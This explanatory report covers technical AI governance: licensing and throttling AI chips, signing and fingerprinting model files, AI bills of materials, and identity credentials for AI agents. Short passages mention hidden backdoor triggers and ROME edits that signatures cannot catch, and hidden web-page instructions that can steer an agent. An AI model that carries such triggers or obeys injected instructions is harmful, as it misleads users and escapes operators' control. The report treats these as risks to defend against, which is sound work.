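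Intel's processor serial number is a closer precedent. In January 1999, Intel announced that each new Pentium III processor would contain a unique number that software could read, and promoted it for secure online shopping and tracking company computers. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could have used the number to follow a person from one site to another. Intel offered a way to switch it off and then left it out of later processors. The number was also weak proof of identity because it had no secret key behind it, so a website could not tell a real serial number from one that altered software had made up. Location verification can avoid both faults if the chip signs its replies and answers only authorised landmarks.

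Supporters of the Chip Security Act stress that it cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Jacobs reported that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU or change how it runs, so if Nvidia finds one of its chips in a prohibited country, the company can report the chip but not shut it down. Foster wants to go further and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence for operating advanced GPUs.

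## Proposals for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence

Investigators who find a diverted chip can prosecute the seller and refuse further exports, but the chip keeps working for its new owner. Representative Foster plans a bill to address this. Infobae reported in November 2026 that the bill would make each advanced processor verify a licence before connecting. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת* described a stricter rule, in which a chip needs an active licence to run at all. A check that happens only on connection might never affect a chip on a closed network. The bill's text, due in 2027, will have to specify which rule applies.

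In May 2025 he told Reuters about a similar plan, with rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* says blocking a chip would be significantly harder than locating it.

### How offline licensing works

An order to switch off may never reach a smuggled chip, because its owner can keep it off the internet and shield it from radio signals. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops a machine when permission runs out. Nobody has to send the chip anything to stop it. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the permission is a small file that can travel by email or on a storage device. Combined with the chip identifier from an earlier design, by Petrie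 (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, the exchange has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identifier and builds in the public key of a licensing authority, such as a regulator.
2. The chip generates a fresh random number, and its owner sends this number and the identifier to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the identifier, the random number and an amount of use.
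4. The chip checks all three against its own records and the public key, then adds the amount to a counter.
5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Suppose the authority licenses chip A-17, in Kuala Lumpur, for 1,000 hours, or almost 42 days of continuous running. Petrie's 2024 design measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. At 1.5 billion ticks a second, the licence would allow

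1,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10⁹ = 5.4 × 10¹⁵ ticks

The owner might try to get more use out of the file.

| Attempt | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Change 1,000 hours to 9,000 | The signature no longer fits the licence |
| Load the licence onto chip B-02 | The identifier does not match |
| Load it onto A-17 a second time | A-17 has generated a new random number |
| Write a new licence | Only the authority has the private key |

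If someone unplugs A-17 after 400 hours and ships it to Shenzhen, the remaining 600 hours are lost, because the counter in both of Petrie's designs loses its contents when the power goes off. The smuggler then needs a new licence from an authority that still believes the chip is in Kuala Lumpur.

Licensing depends on knowing where chips are, because an authority that relied on the owner's word would issue licences for chips that had been moved elsewhere. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case, for example, could have applied by email for licences for servers that were already in China. Petrie suggests random inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. The authority could also require each chip to send a fast signed reply to a nearby landmark server before each renewal.

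The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal to renew it takes effect. If the authority decides to cut off an owner who never unplugs the chip, it may have to wait the full 1,000 hours for the licence to expire. A 24-hour licence shortens the wait to a day but requires about 42 times as many renewals.

Petrie's 2024 design normally replaces the random number with a licence number. The chip permanently records the highest number it has used and rejects any licence that isn't higher. This lets an owner keep spare licences and restart the chip without asking the authority, but the owner could also stockpile licences to keep the chip running after the authority refuses new ones. The record also uses scarce memory, since a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits that nobody can reset. Five years of continuous running would use 44 licences of 1,000 hours, or 1,825 daily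 ones.

The two designs also differ in how hard the check is to remove. The 2024 version is firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 indicates that the chip already rejects firmware without a valid signature and can refuse older versions. Petrie therefore estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, but he acknowledged that an attacker with expensive equipment might defeat the check.

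The 2025 version spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each circuit checks its own licence and controls an essential operation, such as passing data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. Issuing the licences is a larger burden, because every circuit generates its own random number and so needs its own licence. For a million chips with 1,000 circuits each and two renewals a day, he calculates a total of 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

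### From withheld updates to full shutdown

The mildest penalty for a chip without a licence is that the manufacturer refuses to update it. The chip still runs as fast as before but misses security fixes and new features, which a smuggler might tolerate for years. The penalty is much harsher if the chip needs updates to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, that could require new firmware every three months and block the chip without it. Refusing an update would then shut the chip down within three months.

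*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The chip would still be usable for small jobs, but a job that normally takes 1,000 hours would take more than 11 years.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested gentler limits on a simulated Nvidia A100. Restricting parts of the chip's memory system cut performance by up to 80%. Adding delay to the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, slowed a language model's text generation but barely affected its prompt processing. Shrinking the cache mainly slowed prompt processing. The method is meant to slow an AI system that may be misbehaving, so that people have time to investigate. It would do less against smugglers with many chips, since five chips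 slowed by 80% can together do roughly the work of one at full speed.

Blocking fast links between chips targets large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data. One proposal that Ansari reviews would allow full-speed links only within an approved group of chips and limit links outside it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. A diverted chip could still run a small model by itself. The restriction is becoming less effective because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

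Full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. A new licence normally restarts the chip, but some designs would permanently disable it if it detects tampering. They would do this by blowing microscopic fuses inside the chip, so a false alarm would destroy it.

### Objections and replies

Offline licensing makes the authority's private key extremely valuable. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences and defeat the system. If someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop as their licences ran out, and nobody could restart them. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several independent parties.

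The number of signatures a licence requires also determines who can shut the chips off. If any two of three regulators can sign, a thief needs two keys to forge a licence, and no single regulator can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all three must sign, forgery is harder, but any one regulator can stop every chip. Ansari considers this concentration of power a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because many countries would not accept foreign control over their computers. Designs that share the power among governments exist only in outline.

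An attacker could also steal the manufacturer's firmware key and use it to make altered firmware look genuine. That firmware could remove the licence check or halt the chip.

Faults could stop legitimate work even if nobody attacks the system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that false alerts that are rare on each chip can still disrupt a large cluster. If each chip wrongly stopped once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one false stop a day on average. A single stop can interrupt a training run that needs all the chips at once.

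Petrie proposes handling lost connections by issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. A power cut would still be a problem. Every counter in his 2025 design starts at zero when the power returns, so a data centre using random numbers would have to wait for the authority before it could restart. Spare numbered licences would avoid the wait, but they would also allow stockpiling.

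Chips already sold are harder to bring into the system. A firmware update might add licensing to some of them, and Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Smugglers have little reason to install it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the rules need only cover new chips, because older ones will make up a shrinking share of the total. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, today's chips would provide a sixteenth of the total in 40 months. But the share will start to shrink only once manufacturers sell chips with the mechanism, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that every sale before then adds to the stock without it.

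Buyers may also prefer a supplier whose chips need no permission to run. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that licensing could help American companies keep customers. It says controls on individual chips could reduce the need for broad export controls, which risk alienating partner countries and shifting chip supply chains away from the United States. Licensing would benefit customers who would otherwise get no American chips, but those who can already buy them without a licence check would only lose by it.

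### Nvidia, China and the kill-switch dispute

At the end of July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. The experts' reported claim is poor evidence that the H20 had an off-switch, but the summons shows that suspicion alone could endanger sales to a large buyer.

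Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that also rejected any future requirement: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He noted that the company's chips are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

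Reber's post describes a kill switch as a control that can disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. Offline licensing differs in that the owner would know about the check and handle the licence files. CNAS argues that the method needs no secret monitoring or backdoor. It would also apply the method mainly to specialised data-centre chips, which excludes many of the machines on Reber's list. His objection to central control still applies, because an owner who depends on renewals can lose the use of the chip without consenting, and a hacker could cause the same loss by cutting off the supply of licences.

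Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to keep it out of this dispute. CAIS Action Fund replies to Nvidia that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring one. A manufacturer could still add a licence check voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law, as Foster proposes.

### What exists in late 2026

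Companies already sell the main technologies these proposals need. CNAS notes that iPhones use on-chip checks to block unauthorised applications, and that Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Intel On Demand comes closer to licensing by requiring customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor features, which shows that a chip can enforce a licence in ordinary commercial use. But Intel's customers usually have a contract with the company and much less to gain from breaking the lock than a smuggler would.

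In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally removed the limit from one model when it released a test driver. Petrie's 2024 design would be open to the same kind of error, because one faulty but correctly signed firmware release could let owners avoid the licence check until they installed a later version.

No one has publicly demonstrated a complete offline licensing system on an AI chip. In April 2026, Ansari placed hardware off-switches and remote disablement among the mechanisms that still need research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Ansari gave a lower rating, speculative, to limits on links built into the chips. Petrie's distributed circuits exist only as a design, and Ma and Forzani's memory limits have run only in simulation.

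CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make the security strong enough, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. If Congress passed Foster's bill in 2027 and the companies started work then, licensed chips would become widespread between about 2032 and 2035.

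## Signing and recognising model files

A key can't be hidden in a model file as it can in a chip, so the file's identifier has to come from its contents. A hash works well because exact copies of a file have the same hash. If the publisher signs the hash, users can also check who released the file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that a single signature covers a whole release. A release usually includes the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file that describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service that the standard supports, signing and checking take five steps:

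1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the release.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. It records the signing in a public log that allows only additions.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

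Someone who alters a file cannot hide the change by correcting the manifest, because the signature would then fail.

A publisher who signs with the same key for years has to guard it for years, because a thief could use it to sign anything. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore avoids this by issuing a certificate that is tied to the publisher's login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log. If an employee secretly signed a bad model in the company's name, the signature would be valid, but the log would show a release the company had not planned, which it would notice only if someone there read the log.

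Users also have to know whose signature to expect. In spring 2026, an impostor copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model to a new page on Hugging Face, a public site that hosts millions of models. According to *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026), the page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the impostor had probably inflated the number. The release included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. The impostor could have signed the release under the name it used, "Open-OSS", and the signature would have been valid. If OpenAI had signed the real model, a user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake.

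Signing only the weights is not enough, because an impostor can copy them along with their signature and put a harmful script beside them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers commonly sign only some of their files, and that signatures covering the whole release are rare on open model sites.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM announced in October 2025 that it had begun signing its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. It has continued with later versions, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* page still calls signing an experimental feature. The page gives separate instructions for checking versions up to 4.2 and versions from 5.0 onward.

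Recent counts of signed models are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that few users check signatures. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe. It looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 program files that used these models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Developers who use flagged models may be less careful than most, and some companies may check models before their programmers receive them. Even so, the flagged models appeared in 5,040 software projects.

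Signing is also far from universal in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to source code and noted that security-conscious developers account for a disproportionate share.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign with keys they manage themselves. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that few did, probably because managing the keys takes effort and slows uploads. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that requiring signatures increases their number, while good tools improve their quality. The hard part was getting people to start signing, since those who did usually continued.

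Google and its model-sharing site Kaggle have built a prototype that removes this first step. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that the site signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. Signing would then take almost no effort, but anyone who took over an account could publish validly signed models.

### Using a bill of materials to find a flawed model

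A signature helps an operator check one model. If someone later finds a flaw in that model, the operator also needs to know which systems use it. An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software libraries in a system, with their identifiers. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies keep for ordinary programs.

One of the flagged models, a sentiment classifier called lxyuan/distilbert-student, shows how far a flaw can spread. The security database flagged it because its weights are stored in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a program loads the file. Nguyen and colleagues found the model in 449 software projects and 82 public web applications. Developers had also fine-tuned it (trained it further on their own data) to make 24 new models.

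A hypothetical hotel chain runs five AI systems and has a bill of materials for each. The flawed model in this example is real.

| System | Model in use | Base model listed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review sorter | distilbert-student | None | Withdraw |
| Complaint router | Router-2 | distilbert-student | Withdraw |
| Survey reader | Survey-3 | Router-2 | Withdraw |
| Booking assistant | An unrelated model | None | Keep running |
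| Newsletter writer | Mailer-1, from a supplier | Left blank | Ask the supplier |

The chain first searches its lists for distilbert-student and finds the review sorter and the complaint router. The router runs Router-2, a model fine-tuned from the flawed one, so the chain searches for Router-2 and finds the survey reader. It then searches for the survey reader's model, Survey-3, and finds nothing more. A single search would have missed the survey reader, because that tool's list includes only the immediate parent of its model. Ordinary software has the same problem on a larger scale. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that when programmers discovered the Log4Shell flaw in a common software library, some programs contained that library twelve layers down in their dependencies.

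After withdrawing the three systems, the chain can check which of them have the flaw. A developer who saves a fine-tuned model in SafeTensors, a format that holds only data, removes the danger of hidden code in the pickle file. Developers had made this change for only four of the 24 real fine-tuned versions. Changing the format would not remove a flaw in the weights themselves, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

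The newsletter writer shows what happens when a list has gaps, and real lists have many. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to build lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave the lists an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. Every list had the model's name and version, and about 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named any datasets and only 211 had a description with real content. The tool could use only what publishers had put on their pages, so better software alone would not fill most of these gaps.

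A complete list can still be wrong. Grác and Ukrop point out in *Unpacking AI's black box* that most users cannot check whether a list matches the model they received, and that no standard for these lists is widely used. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the common formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. A signature does not prove that a list is accurate, because a publisher can sign a false one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries still advise organisations to require a bill of materials. Even with unverified lists, the hotel chain identified three systems to withdraw and one to investigate.

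### What a hash and a signature miss

If Mailer-1's supplier doesn't know what the model came from, comparing hashes won't help. A hash identifies an exact sequence of data, and almost anything a developer does to a model changes that sequence. Fine-tuning might move a weight from 0.5127 to 0.5131. Compression, which makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely, might round the same weight to 0.51. Either change gives the weight file a completely different hash, though the model may behave much as before. A list of banned hashes that included distilbert-student's would miss all 24 of its fine-tuned versions.

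The original publisher's signature doesn't cover the new files either. Whoever made the changes can sign the new files, and that signature will be valid even if they don't mention the original.

A valid signature also does not show that a model is safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that checking a hash or signature only compares a file with what its source published, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication. Similarly, Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but do not mean that anyone has audited its models, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026).

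Grác and Ukrop describe ROME, a research method that can change a single fact in a model by adjusting relatively few weights. An edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Boston, or give customers who need help a criminal's phone number. Anyone could once download a model edited with ROME from Hugging Face. Grác and Ukrop knew of no way to detect such edits. If a publisher edited a model this way and then signed it, the model would pass every check in the OpenSSF standard.

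### Recognising a model by its weights

A model fingerprint is a measurement that, unlike a hash, is meant to stay nearly the same when someone modifies the model. It differs between separately trained models because their training runs start from different random numbers and end with unrelated weights, even if the models have the same structure. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model still resembles the original.

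A dispute in South Korea showed how easily comparing models' weights can mislead. The government was funding companies, including Upstage, to build AI models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model Upstage had released, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko reported a cosine similarity of 96.8% between certain weights in the two models.

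Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For lists a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squares. A result of 1 means that the lists are identical apart from scale. The trouble is that two lists of positive numbers close to 1 will score highly whatever their pattern. Take these two:

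a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9)

b = (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9)

Their cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.04, or 0.99. But knowing whether a number in a is high or low doesn't help us predict the matching number in b. To show this, we subtract the average, 1, from every number. The lists become (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and their similarity falls to 0. Cosine similarity calculated after subtracting each list's average is called the Pearson correlation.

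Ko had compared the LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of signals inside a model and are usually positive. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied that these weights would look alike in any two language models. On 2 January, he showed about 70 industry and government officials the company's training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, Digital Today reported. Ko apologised the next day for making the claim before checking it further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

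Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later repeated the comparison with the corrected measure and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. It found a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and INTELLECT-3, a model whose developers had fine-tuned it from GLM. Phi, an independent Microsoft model, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with both Solar and GLM but a correlation of only 0.02 with each. If Ko had included an unrelated model in the first analysis, the high cosine similarity would not have looked suspicious.

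The new figures removed the evidence against Upstage but could not clear the company, because LayerNorm weights make up only about two in every million of Solar's weights. The training records were better evidence because they showed how the model had developed, which nobody could learn from the finished file. However, the records came from Upstage itself.

A more reliable method compares several parts of the model. Cisco, the networking company, released a free tool in April 2026 that first compares two models' configurations. If that is inconclusive, it combines five measurements of their weights into one score. Cisco also supplied fingerprints for about 150 base models, so a user can search these for the parent of an unknown model. In the hotel example, the chain could run the tool on Mailer-1 if the supplier had provided the weights.

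Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that the tool classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. It recognised every model that had undergone only ordinary fine-tuning or compression, and all four errors involved extreme changes to a model's structure. The published error rates imply that the tool missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one of the 56 unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one new model against 150 base models would produce two or three false matches. The rate in normal use is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately included misleading pairs, but a match should still lead to further investigation before anyone makes an accusation.

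### Recognising a model by its answers

Many companies let customers use a model without giving them its weights. If a suspected copy is offered this way, the original model's owner can test it only by sending it prompts. One method is to train the original to give unusual answers to a few secret prompts. If the suspected copy gives the same answers, it probably came from the original.

Suppose the owner has five secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each answer by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance of five matches is

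0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

or one in 10 billion. Requiring all five would almost never implicate an innocent developer, but it could easily miss a copy, because further training may make a model forget some of the answers. The last column of the table assumes that a modified copy still has a 70% chance of giving each answer.

| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Chance that a modified copy passes |
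|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 17% |
| At least 4 | 1 in 20 million | 53% |
| At least 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 84% |
| At least 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| At least 1 | 1 in 20 | 99.8% |

The right threshold depends on how many models the owner tests. Three matches would be strong evidence against a single model the owner already suspected. But Erfan and colleagues counted about 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, and a search through all of them would turn up about 29 unrelated models with at least three matches. Requiring four matches would usually eliminate these false positives, but it would also miss nearly half of the modified copies. Using more prompts would reduce both kinds of error.

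These odds hold only if the matches are independent. If two developers trained their models on the same unusual web page, both models might give the same answers to all five prompts, and the chance of a false accusation would be far higher than one in 10 billion. The owner should therefore try the prompts on many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

The owner also has to show that they chose the prompts before making the accusation. Otherwise, someone could ask two unrelated models thousands of questions and present the five on which they happened to agree. To rule this out, the owner can time-stamp a hash of the prompts and answers when releasing the model, and reveal the prompts and answers only in a dispute. Once the prompts are public, other developers can train their models to answer differently, so the owner needs a new set for the next case.

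### Why nobody can recall a published model

An owner or operator who finds a bad model, or a copy of one, may want to shut it off. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop serving it. But anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers, as Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact* explains. Hugging Face disabled access to the fake Privacy Filter, which stopped new downloads from that page but did not affect existing copies.

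Revoking a signature has even less effect. Sigstore's certificates expire soon after signing, but the signatures remain valid so that people can still verify old models. A model that its publisher has withdrawn therefore still passes the signature check. To warn users, the publisher needs a separate list of withdrawn versions, and users' software has to check it before loading a model.

An organisation can enforce such a list on its own machines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. If the hotel chain's computers load only models whose hashes are on its register, deleting the entries for distilbert-student, Router-2 and Survey-3 will stop all three from loading again. Staff must also restart any system that already has one of them in memory. A list of approved hashes is safer than a list of banned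 ones, because a modified copy has a new hash and will not load unless someone adds that hash to the register. However, someone with a copy on a private computer can load it without checking any list.

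## Identity credentials for AI agents

A single model can run as thousands of agents at once. If one of them floods a shop with orders, banning the model would also stop the agents that work properly. To stop only that agent, the shop needs a way to tell it apart from the rest.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Instances of the same model can behave differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers rarely distinguish between instances. A user account covers all of a person's agents. An API token, a password-like string that lets software use a service, usually identifies its holder only to that service.

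The ID that Chan and colleagues propose contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier could be the system's name followed by a number for the instance, and it lets people look up what others have recorded about the agent. An attribute is any information about the instance, such as a safety certificate, a link to the system's documentation or a list of past incidents. The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would issue a new identifier whenever a user opened a new chat. It would keep the old identifier when a user reloaded a saved chat, because the instance's earlier incidents may help explain what it does next.

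A shop that receives an ID can rely on it only if four conditions hold. An attacker can break three of them.

| Condition | How it could fail | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives as its author wrote it | Tampering: someone alters it on the way to the shop | An encrypted connection |
| The named author wrote it | ID spoofing: a thief writes an ID and puts a well-known deployer's name on it | The deployer's digital signature |
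| It belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing: a thief's agent presents a genuine ID copied from another agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and what the instance sends |
| The shop trusts the author | The shop has no reason to believe this deployer | No technical defence |

Even if all four conditions hold, the ID may be wrong because its author made a mistake. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. An ID that linked to the card would have been out of date.

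An ID can also link an agent to the agents it creates. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies, and each sub-agent shows its ID to a telephone service, which saves the ID with the call record. When victims complain, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and, through its deployer, to the user. The police could probably trace internet addresses instead, so in this case the links might only save time.

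A user can break the link by manually copying the text of an old chat into a new one. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing everything a user types across sessions, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and suitable only for high-stakes uses.

### One request under the IETF draft

The most detailed plan for putting agent identity into practice is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft combines existing standards into an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program, and gives it an identifier from a system designed for workloads. For permissions it uses OAuth, the standard that lets people connect an app to their calendar without giving the app their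 password.

Kasselman and five co-authors, who work for companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the login provider Okta, wrote the July 2026 text. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted it and replaced it with its own version, so details may still change.

Under the July text, the office manager's order for 40 boxes of printer paper could go through these steps:

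1. The office's identity system checks the agent's software and the machine it runs on. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties the identifier "purchasing-agent-7" to a private key.
2. The manager asks for the paper. The agent works out that it needs permission to order from the shop, and directs the manager to the shop's authorization server.
3. The manager logs in and approves the request. The server gives the agent a one-time code.
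4. The agent uses its private key to prove its identity to the server, and exchanges the code for an access token. This is a signed file that carries the grant. It names the agent, the manager, the service and the permitted actions, and it has an expiry time.
5. The agent sends the token with the order. The shop's ordering service checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.
6. The service records the request and its decision.

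The agent never needs the manager's password. This addresses a problem reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found that people were giving their agents too many of their own credentials.

Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model itself access to credentials. If other software holds the credentials and attaches them to requests, hidden instructions on a web page cannot make the model reveal them. The instructions could still make the model request an action that the credentials allow.

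Step 2 is the weakest point because the draft does not specify how an agent turns an instruction in ordinary language into a list of permissions. If the agent misreads the request and asks for permission to buy 400 boxes, the manager has to notice the error on the approval screen.

The agent must turn a click in its own chat window into a grant from the authorization server before it acts, because the click alone does not count as approval. In Zhao's teaching case, the second email had a click but no matching grant, so this rule would have prevented the agent from sending it. The draft suggests that the server ask for approval through a notification on the user's phone, but acknowledges that the existing standard for this does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task.

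Every agent must have exactly one identifier of this kind, but it is not always obvious what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that this question came up at the IETF's 127th meeting, where a joint session of the OAuth and workload-identity groups discussed how OAuth has often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it.

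Whether copies of an agent share an identifier affects both tracing and shutdown. Suppose an office runs 30 copies of its purchasing agent. If they share an identifier, a shop's log cannot show which copy ordered 400 boxes, and cancelling the identifier stops all 30. If each copy has its own, the office can stop only the faulty one, but whoever controls the software can start a fresh copy under a new name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee that builds on AIMS, gives each agent on a shared platform its own identifier and never reassigns it, so an old log entry cannot point to a newer agent.

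Sub-agents complicate this further, and another session at the meeting dealt with tracing delegation from one agent to the next. Flanagan doubts that every service needs the whole chain. A shop may only need proof that the sub-agent is authorized to buy, without knowing who authorized it.

### What the audit record must contain

The draft requires services and other participants to keep logs that reveal tampering, and it lists the minimum contents. The shop's entry for the mistaken order might look like this:

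| Required field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | purchasing-agent-7 |
| Person or system it acted for | The office manager's account |
| Resource or tool | Ordering service |
| Action requested and decision | Place order; allowed |
| Time and request number | 10:02, request 8841 |
| Security check or risk level behind the decision | Software check passed |
| Any revocation and its cause | None |

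The entry would look the same if the agent had ordered 40 boxes, because the draft requires entries to record the action but not details such as the quantity. Likewise, an email service could record that an agent sent a message but not who received it. An investigator could then establish that the agent had permission to send email at 10:02, but not whether a confidential file went to a customer or a competitor.

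The minimum list also omits the user's original instruction, the model version and whether the action succeeded. If one agent acts for another, the record should name the agent that delegated the task, but it need not include the rest of the delegation chain. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain, including the resulting actions, but this is not a requirement, so operators may record less.

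An optional part of the draft could fill some of these gaps. When an order passes through several programs inside the shop, the shop can replace the access token with a transaction token that is valid only for that order. This token can include the amount and a unique number, and it stops working if a program changes the amount. If the shop logged those details, an investigator could see that the order was already for 400 boxes when it arrived and rule out the shop's internal programs as the cause.

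The shop's record doesn't depend on whether the agent's own log is complete, but it covers only requests that reach the shop.

### Narrow grants, short-lived tokens and revocation

The limits on what an agent can do come from its grant, not from the credential that identifies it. Suppose an agent is meant to order 40 boxes of paper at $45 each but orders 400 by mistake. A grant to place orders, with no other limits, would allow the $18,000 purchase. A grant for paper orders of up to $2,000 would block it and still allow the intended $1,800 order, provided the shop's system can enforce a spending limit.

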